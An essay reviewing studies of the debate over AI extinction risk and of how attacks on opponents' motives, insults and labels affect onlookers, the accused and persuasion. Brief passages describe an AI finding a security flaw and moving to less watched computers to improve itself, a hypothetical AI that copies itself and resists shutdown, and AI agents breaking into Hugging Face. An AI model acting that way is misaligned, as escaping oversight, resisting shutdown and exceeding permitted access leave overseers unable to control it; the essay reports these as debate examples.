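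In the September 2026 revision of the study, the researchers compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction, which gave 7,477 pairs that disagreed. The table shows how common each type of premise was in those arguments and how often it was a root of the disagreement. The examples paraphrase LeCun and Yampolskiy.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of roots |
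|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Gradual progress gives people time to make AI safe | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | Superintelligent systems will be unpredictable | 11% | 26% |
| Factual | Existing AI systems already behave in unintended ways | 39% | 19% |
| Moral or evaluative | It would be bad if humanity were destroyed | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | Existential risk means the destruction of humanity | 5% | 4% |

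Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about present facts or values. The 7,477 pairs aren't independent, because each conclusion appears in dozens of them, but causal premises were still clearly overrepresented among the roots after the researchers accounted for this. The method can also find moral disputes where they exist, since about 30% of the roots were evaluative when guests discussed AI and human relationships.

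The exact shares are less reliable than the finding that causal premises are the most common root. Causal premises made up 37% of the roots in the first version of the study, from December 2025, and 40% in the revision. Between the two versions, the moral share rose from 1% to 11% and the definitional share fell from 17% to 4%.

More than half of the causal arguments about extinction dealt with two questions: whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it, and how quickly decisive abilities could emerge. Rosenberg and colleagues had found much the same among their 22 participants, using a different method. Both studies also found that people differ over what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for extinction can't be tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI might find a security flaw, move to less closely watched computers and improve itself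 there. Koçak and colleagues traced the two men's disagreement partly to whether a story like Yudkowsky's is a testable claim.

Of the 216 causal arguments about extinction that the researchers catalogued, 10, or just under 5%, were themselves diagnoses of opponents. One attributed fear of AI to the status anxiety of prominent men in science, who are used to being the smartest people around. Another called the fear a new religion, and two blamed a century of films and novels about robots. On the other side, six described complacency or denial.

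In the six arguments about denial, unlike the other four, the claim is that people who find the danger unsettling will take too few precautions. That is a prediction about how society will behave, so it is part of the case for danger. The claim about status anxiety gives no reason to think AI is safe. The low total probably makes the debate as a whole look better than it is, because a guest with three hours to talk has more room to give reasons than someone posting on X.

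### Reasons that could hide motives

None of this proves that motives are absent. A person who wants AI to be safe can learn the skeptics' arguments, repeat them fluently and sincerely believe they are decisive. Koçak and colleagues say they assume only that speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. In the first version of the study, the guest never stated about half of the causal premises, and the models added them to make the argument hold together. Such a method will make almost anyone seem to have reasoned their way to a conclusion. Both studies show that reasons are enough to explain the disagreement, so a critic who prefers to explain it by motive needs separate evidence.

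Some of the results are compatible with explanations based on motives. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, company leaders were more optimistic than academics, which is consistent with money affecting their judgment but not with their using fear to sell AI. Guests from the media and creative work tended to be pessimistic, which fits the idea that AI threatens their professions. But these differences could also arise because people learn different things in different jobs, or because optimists are more likely to start AI companies.

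In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when they learn something important, but they can't rule out conformity. One forum reader argued that the concerned group had more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. A superforecaster could raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 2% without giving up anything comparable.

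The best available test of people's stated reasons would use forecasts they made in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code and data behind the project, includes each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. Once a crux is settled, the institute could ask the same people for new estimates and compare them with what they said they would believe. If the skeptic in the earlier example stayed at 1% after METR found an AI that could copy itself and resist shutdown, the skeptic's stated reasons would look less like the real ones. The same would be true of a concerned participant who reached 2030 without any such finding and was still as worried as before. However, skeptics may have imagined a milder event than the one that occurs, or concerned participants a worse one, so the institute would also have to ask what they had pictured.

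Researchers could also test for special pleading by giving both groups long theoretical arguments about subjects in which neither has a stake. If the concerned also trust these arguments more than the other group does, the difference is a general habit of thought. If they are more trusting only when the subject is AI, attachment to the conclusion becomes a better explanation.

To test whether a financial stake affects how people judge AI risk, researchers would need people whose stake changes while their information stays roughly the same. They could collect anonymous forecasts from employees of an AI company before and after some of them sell their shares, and compare the sellers with colleagues on the same teams who kept theirs. If the sellers became more worried and their colleagues didn't, that would be evidence for Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand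 something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

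## How attacks on motive affect onlookers

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested whether discrediting a scientist changes how people judge claims they can't check. They ran the experiment with 439 American college students, then repeated it with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. Participants read scientific claims, some followed by a sentence discrediting the research or the scientist, and rated how much they favoured or opposed each claim.

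The researchers invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. In one, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma reports that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each participant saw 12 claims like this, along with 12 others that disguised the purpose of the study. Six of the 12 claims stood alone, and the other six each came with a different kind of attack. The researchers then compared the ratings of attacked claims with the average ratings of the same claims without an attack. The table shows how much each attack lowered the ratings, as an effect size (*d*).

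| Attack | What participants read about Martinez | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the data | The study had no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fraud in this study | Investigators found that he had made up some of the data | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fraud in earlier work | Investigators found that he had made up data in an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.41 | 0.58 |
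| Poor education | His degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field thought him sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The consultancy did about as much damage as the missing control group, although a paid consultant can run a good study. Barnes and colleagues had predicted that purely personal attacks would do less damage. Among the adults, the consultancy seemed to do more damage than the flaw in the data, but that difference could easily be chance.

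The two attacks on competence had almost no effect. Barnes and colleagues suggest that doubts about someone's honesty destroy trust more effectively than doubts about their ability. The difference may also come from how specific the attacks were. The consultancy and the fraud investigations were specific facts tied to a named company or committee, while "sloppy" was the opinion of unnamed colleagues and the bad university was also unnamed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every attack on honesty was also specific.

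A critic who has already found a hole in an argument may gain little by adding a personal attack. The charge of fraud in this study discredits both the data and the scientist, but it did no more damage than the missing control group alone. Perhaps the first blow leaves little trust for a second one to destroy. (No participant read about the missing control group and the consultancy together, which would have been a more direct test.)

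The participants had no prior views on the foot powder and no reason to believe in it except a scientist's word, so it made sense for them to care who the scientist was. Most people who hear that warnings about AI are a sales pitch have also seen films about AI, used a chatbot and heard other experts, and they can still draw on all of these after one speaker is discredited. The participants also read each charge as a plain statement of fact, whereas in the AI debate it usually comes from an opponent, and the accused can reply.

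The experiment also lacked a group that never saw the claims. It therefore can't show whether the attacks only cancelled the scientist's influence, which would often be reasonable, or made people more hostile to the claims than if they had never seen them.

### When the critic has something to gain

Onlookers seem to care less about a conflict of interest when it belongs to the person raising doubts. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people were given 16 short newspaper articles about real findings from *Nature* and *Science*. In every article, a second expert called the finding debatable. The researchers varied whether this critic worked in the relevant field and whether the critic had a conflict of interest. In one article, the critic worked either at a university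 or for a company that made weight-loss pills.

The participants were 105 psychology students, 110 people of 22 nationalities recruited online, and 105 Australians recruited online. All three groups believed the original finding less when the critic worked in the relevant field, with effect sizes between 0.14 and 0.32. The critic's stake made a detectable difference only among the students, who rated their belief at 6.06 out of 10 when the critic had a stake and 5.67 when the critic didn't (*d* = 0.21).

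Participants in the third experiment did notice when critics had a stake. They rated those critics' trustworthiness at 3.96 out of 10, compared with 4.95 for the others (*d* = 0.40), but believed the disputed findings no more firmly as a result. An accusation can therefore reduce trust in a person without changing opinions about the subject. If people treat AI in the same way, reminding them that Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips would make them trust Huang less without making them more worried about extinction.

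This may be consistent with the foot powder experiment. There, the person attacked was the only one vouching for the claim, while here each finding still had its own scientist supporting it. Participants also had to notice an affiliation for themselves, and in the third experiment they were better at spotting whether a critic had relevant expertise than whether the critic had a stake. Expertise may have mattered here when "sloppy" had not because readers can see at once that a microbiologist may not be the best judge of evolutionary ecology.

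### Insults

Attacks on motive often come with insults. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) tested the effect of insults in four experiments with 3,226 Americans. Participants read an invented social media exchange in which one user spread misinformation and another answered it. Three experiments were about a vaccine against a fictitious disease, and the fourth was about genetically modified food. One version of the answer was polite, and the other made the same arguments but added swearing, direct insults and words in capital letters. In three of the experiments, some participants saw no answer at all.

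| Comparison | Attitude (*d*) | Intention to get the vaccine or buy the food (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite answer against no answer | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Hostile answer against no answer | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Hostile answer against polite answer | −0.13 | −0.08 |

Hostile answers were only slightly less persuasive. Before the two largest experiments, Schmid and Werner decided to care only about effects of at least 0.2, and both averages in the bottom row are smaller than that. Hostility did hurt the speaker's reputation, since readers thought the hostile answer much less competent (*d* = −0.80). Schmid and Werner suggest that this reduced persuasion so little because hostility may also help, for example by making the speaker seem authentic or drawing attention to the message.

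But the hostile user still answered the misinformation. No group read the insults alone, which would have been more like psychologizing.

A Viennese experiment came closer. In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025) randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to five groups. Four groups watched a YouTuber claim that medical science rests on lies going back to Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch, who helped establish that germs cause disease. The fifth watched a video about shining shoes. Three of the groups that saw the YouTuber then read eight comments on his video, four of them supportive. The other four were personal attacks on him in one group, factual comments in another, and two of each in the third. One commenter wrote that he had no idea what he was talking about and had found an excuse for his lack of education,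 while a factual comment was that doctors can treat tuberculosis and cholera thanks to Koch.

The comments had no detectable effect on trust in scientists, support for research funding, interest in science, belief in its benefits or belief in conspiracies. However, participants rated critical comments as less trustworthy when they were personal attacks (2.78 on a scale from 1 to 5) than when they were factual (3.28). The mixed set scored 3.30, so including two attacks alongside factual comments did not visibly lower the rating.

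The lack of any change in attitudes is weak evidence that facts and insults work equally well. Participants rated their interest in science at 80 out of 100 on average and found the YouTuber untrustworthy even without any comments, so there was little damage for a good comment to repair. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the researchers would probably also have missed a small effect.

### Rude comments and polarization

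In the best-known study of rude online comments, *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues looked for opposite effects on different readers, which an average would hide. They chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a tiny scale, because few people knew much about it. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *The Nasty Effect* (2013), more than 1,000 people read a balanced article about silver nanoparticles, which kill bacteria but may contaminate water. Half saw polite comments underneath and half saw rude ones. The researchers report that the rude comments polarized readers' views of the risk according to how religious they were and how much they already supported the technology.

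In a radio interview, WFDD's *Nasty Effect*, co-author Dominique Brossard called the study's rude comments "quite tame" and wondered what more outrageous ones would do. Anderson and colleagues think people who find a discussion hostile may fall back on their existing values instead of considering the information. If that also happens with AI, an exchange of insults about cults and denial could push readers who began with only slight leanings further apart, even if the average level of worry stayed the same.

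How often this happens is uncertain. A replication at the University of Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), tested rude comments about nanotechnology and nuclear power on 162 people. The comments polarized readers on nuclear power, where the effect depended on their existing attitudes, but not on nanotechnology, the subject of the original study. Each combination of technology and comment type had only about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Schmid and Werner, with a much larger sample, found no consistent sign that hostility affected some kinds of reader more than others. They looked at traits such as readers' own aggressiveness and how much the issue mattered to them, but not at religion.

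### The label "conspiracy theory"

People can use the label "conspiracy theory" to dismiss both an idea and those who hold it, much as they use "doomer cult" and "AI risk denier". In 2016, the psychologist Michael Wood reported that the label didn't make people believe an idea less. In *Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?*, Dentith, Husting and Orr (2023) describe Wood's two experiments and dispute the conclusion that others have drawn from them.

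In one experiment, 150 people read about real and made-up conspiracies labeled either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In a second, 800 Americans read a news article about a fictional scandal in Canadian politics, which it called either a "conspiracy theory" or "corruption allegations". The label made no detectable difference in either experiment, and the second was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. But the article used the phrase "conspiracy theory" only once, and few of the participants cared about Canadian politics.

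Dentith and colleagues tested a subject on which Americans already had opinions, the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They gave each of 1,000 American adults one of three statements and asked them to rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 10. The first said only that people other than Lee Harvey Oswald had been involved. The second added that this "conspiracy theory" was justified. The third said that the "unjustified belief" in other people's involvement was "just another conspiracy theory".

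With the first statement, 47.8% of people strongly believed that others were involved, compared with 51.4% with the second and 29.6% with the third. Dentith and colleagues conclude that the label alone has no effect, as Wood found, but that dismissing an idea as "just" a conspiracy theory changes people's answers considerably.

The third statement is a poor test of the label, though, because it also calls the belief unjustified, which might have had the same effect on its own. It also reverses the question, so people who believed in a conspiracy had to *disagree* with it. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and here that habit would look like disbelief in a conspiracy. The averages fit this explanation. Agreement averaged 6.25 out of 10 for the first statement and about 5.2 for the third, so both groups leaned towards agreeing on average, even though the two statements contradict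 each other. Part of the apparent effect is probably real, but nobody can tell from this study how much.

Dentith and colleagues make the better point that both studies leave out some effects of labels. A label can lower someone's standing or make people reluctant to speak without changing what anyone believes, and an anonymous survey won't detect that. Jeff Clune described an effect of this kind when he said that admitting to worry about AI was once dangerous for a researcher's career.

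### Exposing a technique

A critic can attack the way an opponent argues without attacking the opponent. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, psychologists at the University of Erfurt, compared two ways of answering someone who spreads misinformation about science. A *topic rebuttal* gives the facts about the subject, while a *technique rebuttal* exposes the faulty method of argument. If someone says that nobody should take a vaccine until it is 100% safe, a topic rebuttal would describe the vaccine's safety record. A technique rebuttal would point out that this is an impossible expectation, because no medical product, not even aspirin, is 100% safe. The psychologists also listed four other techniques: citing fake experts, selecting convenient evidence, using false logic and alleging conspiracies.

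Six experiments with 1,773 people, five about vaccination and one about climate change, tested both kinds of rebuttal. Each kind reduced the influence of the misinformation, with effect sizes of about 0.3 for technique rebuttals and between 0.2 and 0.3 for topic rebuttals. Using both together brought no clear further benefit. Even with a rebuttal, people usually ended up somewhat less favourable to vaccination or climate action than they had been before the debate.

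Onlookers can check a technique rebuttal against what the opponent said, but they can't check a diagnosis of denial this way. For example, if a rebuttal points out that an opponent is demanding 100% safety from a vaccine, onlookers can find that demand in the opponent's words. They can see that it is unreasonable regardless of who makes it, without knowing beforehand whether the vaccine is safe.

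Both sides of the AI debate use arguments that one could answer this way. Refusing to worry until an AI has wiped out humanity sets an impossible standard, and so does wanting to ban any AI whose makers can't prove that it will never do harm. A list of failed predictions of doom is selective if it leaves out scientists' correct warnings about the ozone layer.

The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because calling someone a fake expert attacks a person, although people can at least look up credentials. Schmid and Werner also attribute motives to science deniers, writing that they reject evidence because it threatens their economic, social or psychological interests, but the people in their experiments didn't read this. The results can show only a limited amount about AI, because the experimenters always chose subjects on which there was a scientific consensus and had the person giving the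 rebuttal defend it. There is no such consensus on whether AI will cause human extinction. An onlooker can learn from a technique rebuttal that one argument is bad, but that argument's conclusion might still be true.

A presenter can also warn an audience about a misleading method in advance. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this by showing 887 people, mainly university students, mock television debates about vaccination. Some had first read an explanation of false balance, in which a programme gives equal time to two positions with very unequal evidence. This warning did not mention the motives of the guest who opposed vaccination, but it reduced that guest's influence. Having five guests on the side of science and one against, instead of three on each side, made no detectable difference.

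Plain explanations may also be more persuasive than clever ones. In *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, Little and Sulik (2025) studied replies to the question "why are there still monkeys?", which people post online as though it refuted evolution. Americans who accepted evolution and those who rejected it both found literal explanations of the faulty reasoning more persuasive than analogies that mimicked the original question. People may rate a reply as persuasive without being persuaded by it, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that comparing AI skeptics to climate deniers, or AI companies to tobacco companies, convinces onlookers as much as it pleases the writer's own side.

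### When an attack on motive works

Attacks on motive seem most likely to sway onlookers when they are specific and documented, and when onlookers can't check the target's claims. Model Republic's report tracing payments to influencers fits this description quite well, because readers who had taken the posts for independent opinions would learn that they were paid for. Calling the whole subject of AI risk a "PR game" is more like calling Martinez sloppy, because it gives onlookers no particular fact to consider.

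The case for documentation is partly an inference. The experimenters invented Martinez's consultancy, and the accusation worked anyway because it sounded like an established fact. A false but precise accusation can presumably work too, at least until someone checks it. None of the experiments included a reply from the accused or a later correction, so they can't show how long the damage lasts or how much an accuser who turns out to be wrong is harmed. The unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm was booking Jacob Coxon's interviews made a specific charge, but an onlooker has less reason to believe them than a contract or an invoice.

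Evidence about the accused person's motives should weaken their arguments less than their testimony, but people may not distinguish the two as carefully as they should. Barnes and colleagues tested only claims that rested on a scientist's research.

None of these experiments tested how onlookers react when someone attributes an opponent's views to fear, vanity, denial or cult membership. Researchers could adapt the foot powder study by showing readers a claim about AI from an unfamiliar expert. They would then tell some readers that the expert owns shares in an AI company, others that the expert is in denial, and others what is wrong with the claim. To resemble the real debate, the study would also need participants who already had opinions about AI, and a group that read the expert's reply.

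## How attacks on motive affect the people accused

People accused of holding a view out of fear, greed or loyalty can look for that motive in their own minds, which an onlooker can't do. They usually don't find it. Psychologists can explain fairly well why they don't, and how such accusations make a quarrel worse. Much less evidence supports the popular claim that an accusation makes people hold their original view more firmly.

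### Why the charge looks false from the inside

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, begin with "naive realism", the conviction that one sees things as they are. People keep this conviction even after learning how much the senses contribute to what they perceive. It leads them to diagnose their opponents in three steps:

1. I see the world as it is, and that goes for political events as well as physical objects.
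2. Other reasonable people with the same information should therefore see it as I do.
3. If they don't, the cause must be something about them.

Attributing disagreement to bias does little harm when people disagree about a thermostat, but on political questions there are always plenty of biases to blame. The three psychologists mention self-interest, peer pressure, media brainwashing and the wish to reduce dissonance. The theory that AI warnings are marketing attributes them to self-interest, and PauseAI's theory attributes denial to the wish to reduce dissonance.

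The accused person is a naive realist too, and is protected by a "bias blind spot", the tendency to notice bias in everyone but oneself. People have this blind spot partly because they like to think well of themselves, but Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, identifies naive realism and heavy reliance on introspection as two other main sources. Bias mostly works unconsciously, so people who look inward for it find only good reasons for their opinion. They can't look inside an opponent, so they judge him by his actions. According to Princeton University's *Taking a deeper look at how people relate to each other* (2009), most people who learn about the blind spot still claim to be less biased than their peers.

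An AI researcher who hears that his friends or his shares have influenced him without his noticing will probably feel as sure of his innocence as if someone had accused him of lying. But introspection, which can tell him whether he lied, proves very little about an influence he didn't notice. So even a correct diagnosis of self-deception is unlikely to persuade him.

### From disagreement to hostility

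In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin, then both at Princeton, describe a "bias-perception conflict spiral". They argue that people who disagree see each other as biased, so they treat each other more aggressively, which makes each look more biased to the other.

Kennedy and Pronin tested the first link by asking students to read a mock interview in which a university president explained her position on affirmative action. The more a student disagreed with the president, the more biased she seemed. *Biased About Biases*, published by Psychology in Action, explains that the researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference. The students' judgments depended on how far her position was from their own. Students showed the same pattern when they judged two fictitious classmates' views on a grading policy. Many people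 seem to take disagreement itself as a sign of bias, which is the reasoning Ballantyne rejected.

For the second link, participants chose how to deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Some read a psychological profile describing the senator as prone to bias, and others read one describing the senator as fairly objective. Nearly everyone preferred cooperative tactics, such as listening carefully to each point, but participants who thought the senator was biased preferred them less strongly and were more willing to attack the senator's credibility. Of the experiments, this one is closest to psychologizing, because the researchers gave participants a diagnosis of an opponent and observed how they responded. It suggests that an article diagnosing AI skeptics with denial could make readers worried about AI risk more combative towards them.

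Kennedy and Pronin then found that participants thought an opponent who used those competitive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated. Participants were also less hopeful about settling the disagreement peacefully and more inclined to be aggressive in return.

These experiments support each step of the spiral better than the spiral as a whole. The president, the classmates and the senator were fictional, and participants said what they would do instead of doing it. A real dispute may end because someone gets bored or a mutual friend steps in. But Minson (2023) points out that experiments can't reproduce real-world enmity, and perhaps shouldn't, so they may understate how quickly a quarrel escalates. The exchange between Casey Newton and Gary Marcus grew more personal with each round, as Kennedy and Pronin would predict.

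### How each side explains the other's views

Michael Schwalbe, Geoffrey Cohen and Lee Ross studied the same habit in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election* (2020). They asked 870 people what influenced the average Donald Trump supporter and the average Hillary Clinton supporter. Participants rated three respectable influences (careful thought, knowledge of facts and history, and concern for the country) and four biases (misinformation, propaganda, slanted media coverage and self-interest) from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating of the respectable influences minus the average rating of the biases, so a negative score means that participants thought bias was the stronger influence.

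| Who gave the ratings | Score for Trump supporters | Score for Clinton supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | +1.31 | −2.85 |
| Clinton supporters | −3.09 | +1.20 |
| Undecided voters | −1.93 | −1.52 |

Each candidate's supporters rated their own side as more objective than the other, to a similar degree. The gap was large even among people who only leaned towards a candidate (*d* = 0.99), and about twice as large among the strongest supporters. Undecided voters thought both sides were mostly biased.

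Schwalbe and colleagues call the gap between the two ratings the objectivity illusion, and used it to predict how people would react to the presidential debates. Among those with a large illusion, 91% thought their own candidate had won, compared with 64% of those with a small one. Strong supporters have larger illusions, which explains part of this difference, but the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for how strongly people initially supported their candidate. In a second study, of 1,715 people two days before the election, participants with a larger illusion were more willing to call the other candidate's supporters evil and likely to commit terrorism. Both studies observed people's illusions without changing them, so neither can show that the illusion causes hostility. Another factor, such as a combative personality, might produce both.

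A related bias concerns love and hatred. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 Democrats and Republicans why parties get into conflict. Those who rated their own party thought it acted more out of love for its members than out of hatred for its opponents. Those who rated the opposing party thought the reverse. The researchers found the same pattern in representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, whom they asked about support for bombing Gaza and for firing rockets into Israel. (The Palestinians rated hatred as nearly as strong a motive as love on their own side, but still saw much more hatred than love on the other.)

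In another survey of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hatred were less willing to negotiate and less likely to vote for a peace deal. The correlations were weak, at −0.23 and −0.15, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

Waytz and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with money. They asked 331 Democrats and Republicans about the opposing party's motives and offered a randomly chosen group of them a $12 bonus for accurate answers. The table shows the average ratings from the first and last of these experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

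| Party and experiment | Love for its own members | Hatred of its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, first experiment | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Opposing party, first experiment | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Opposing party, last experiment, no bonus | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Opposing party, last experiment, bonus offered | 4.70 | 4.35 |

The offer of a bonus reversed the bias, so people can apparently give a kinder account of their opponents' motives when they have a reason to try. But the researchers had told everyone that their answers would be compared with the opposing party's, so the bonus rewarded people for guessing how their opponents would describe themselves. A Democrat could do that without believing the description. Some of the shift was probably real, because people in the bonus group were also more optimistic about agreement and less inclined to think that their opponents could never change (*d* = 0.24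 for both). However, they were not clearly more willing to negotiate.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same asymmetry among 635 Democrats and Republicans in December 2018 and another 641 in 2019, but didn't repeat the offer of money. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives but no better of their own party's. If the same is true in the AI debate, people who think their opponents are endangering their children or livelihoods will be especially ready to assume those opponents have bad motives.

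Nobody seems to have measured these biases in the two AI camps, whose members accuse each other of greed and cowardice more often than hatred. But the accusations follow the same pattern, because each camp says that it is protecting people and that the other is protecting itself.

Two other habits make accusations about motive harder to settle. *When do we care about political neutrality* found that people generally disapprove of political bias but take it more seriously when it harms their own side. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* cites research in which Democrats and Republicans severely overestimated how much the other party disliked them, and disliked it more as a result. An AI researcher who reads the angriest replies to a post could easily overestimate how much skeptics in general dislike AI researchers.

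### Do accusations and facts backfire?

A message backfires when it moves its audience away from the view it argues for. The idea became famous after political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published a paper about it in 2010. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that correcting fake news could be "worse than useless" if backfire effects were common.

Nyhan and Reifler's evidence for the backfire effect was narrower than its reputation suggests. In 2005 and 2006, they ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, for example about the Iraq war or stem cell research. Some versions included a correction. In two experiments, the correction strengthened belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it. In one of these, conservatives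 who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. The other three experiments showed no such effect.

Two other political scientists, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. They chose 52 issues on which Americans were polarized, tested corrections on more than 10,100 people, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* that none backfired. In another study, with Nyhan and Reifler, they tested a correction of a false statement by Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

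Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, accepts this evidence. He calls backfire effects extremely rare in practice and says journalists exaggerated his original finding. Researchers rarely argue so openly against the popular version of their own best-known result, which makes his review more credible.

But these experiments tested factual corrections. The students read that a claim was false, not that they believed it because they were frightened or belonged to a cult. So neither Nyhan and Reifler's original result nor Wood and Porter's shows whether accusing someone of denial backfires. Kennedy and Pronin came closer to testing accusations, but they measured hostility, not whether people became more certain of their views on affirmative action. Scott Alexander's warning that telling opponents they are biased may entrench them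 is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

### Changing a belief without winning over the person

Someone can accept a fact and still resent the person who supplied it. Nyhan describes studies in which people updated a factual belief but distrusted the source, or assigned blame to suit their politics. Their wider opinions sometimes stayed the same. A skeptic might accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but decide that OpenAI is exaggerating what this means.

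Hostility also has causes other than attacks on motive. Minson and Dorison (2022), in *Toward a psychology of attitude conflict*, propose that a disagreement is more likely to turn into mutual intolerance when people think that the outcome is important, that the other side's actions affect them, and that the evidence is lopsided. All three beliefs are common in the AI debate. People who expect extinction think that skeptics' choices could kill them, skeptics think that alarmed voters could deprive them of useful technology, and many on both sides think the evidence is obvious. These people may well dislike each other even if nobody mentions motives.

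Politeness might improve relations without changing anyone's mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, two months of patient discussion persuaded neither group.

### What moves opponents

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock draws on many experiments in which people read arguments or information about political issues, including gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. He concludes that people on opposite sides usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. Nyhan also reports that information often produces these parallel changes instead of a backlash.

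When two groups change their views by the same amount in the same direction, the change is easy to miss. Suppose worried people rate the danger of AI at 70 out of 100 on average and skeptics rate it at 30. Everyone reads the same good article about the danger, and the averages rise to 73 and 33. The article has persuaded both groups, but they are still 40 points apart. A worried person who then argues with a skeptic will notice the 40-point gap but not the three-point shift, and may decide that skeptics ignore evidence.

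The size of those changes in the example is realistic. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes two experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University with nearly 3,700 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about what schools teach. After recording each person's opinion, the researchers had a language model argue against it in one of four ways:

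- a single paragraph making the strongest general case
- a paragraph tailored to the person's demographic details
- a debate lasting six turns
- a conversation modelled on motivational interviewing, a clinical technique in which questions help people persuade themselves

On average, people moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view. The general paragraph did as well as anything else, and the interview was often the least effective.

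This counts against one practical argument for psychologizing, which is that persuaders have to work out what kind of person an opponent is before choosing what to tell them. But the model had only participants' demographic details, not what they feared or why they held their opinions. A message that addressed those fears and reasons might still be more persuasive.

Argyle and colleagues also measured whether people came to see their political opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. They mostly didn't, even when they had moved towards those opponents' views. The exception was the interactive chats about schools, in which the model's messages included explicit arguments for tolerance. So an argument can change what people think of a policy without making them less hostile to its supporters.

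In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether responding to people's own reasons could change their minds. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to answer that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and roughly a quarter of the believers were no longer confident that it was true.

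That is a much larger change than Argyle and colleagues found, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. A question such as who planned the September 11 attacks has a factual answer, while opinions on immigration depend partly on values. The debates in Argyle's study also didn't start from evidence that participants had chosen themselves. Conspiracy believers are used to being called paranoid, yet many changed their minds when a chatbot addressed their evidence. But the conspiracy study didn't include a group whose chatbot diagnosed them instead, and people may take criticism more easily from a machine than from a rival. AI skeptics and people who fear extinction also aren't conspiracy theorists, and a chatbot couldn't settle their disagreement by looking up the answer.

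Wording may help keep an argument going long enough for evidence to matter. *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), by Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues, studies language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. The researchers trained a program to recognise this language in people's written replies to opponents. Receptive writers tend to acknowledge what the other person has said, mention points of agreement, hedge their own claims and say what they think is true more often than what they think is false. In an argument about AI, a receptive writer might first agree that many predictions of doom have failed, then explain why the prediction about AI might be different.

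Among Wikipedia editors who disagreed, those who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks later in the conversation. This could be because friendlier people both write more receptively and attract friendlier replies. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave some writers brief instructions on how to sound receptive. Readers who disagreed with these writers were more willing to work with them in future than with the other writers, and rated their messages as more persuasive. This is good evidence that receptive wording improves relations, but a message can seem persuasive without changing anybody's opinion.

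Many people avoid talking with an opponent because they expect the conversation to go badly. Wald and colleagues (2024) argue that people overestimate how unpleasant such conversations will be, and may avoid them more than they should. Being accused of greed or denial presumably makes people more reluctant.

### How long the changes last

Costello and colleagues have the best evidence of lasting persuasion. They questioned their participants again after ten days and two months, and the drop in belief had not faded. Coppock and two colleagues found something similar, though weaker, in an experiment with newspaper opinion articles, which still had an effect a month later. Argyle and colleagues measured only the immediate effects of brief exchanges.

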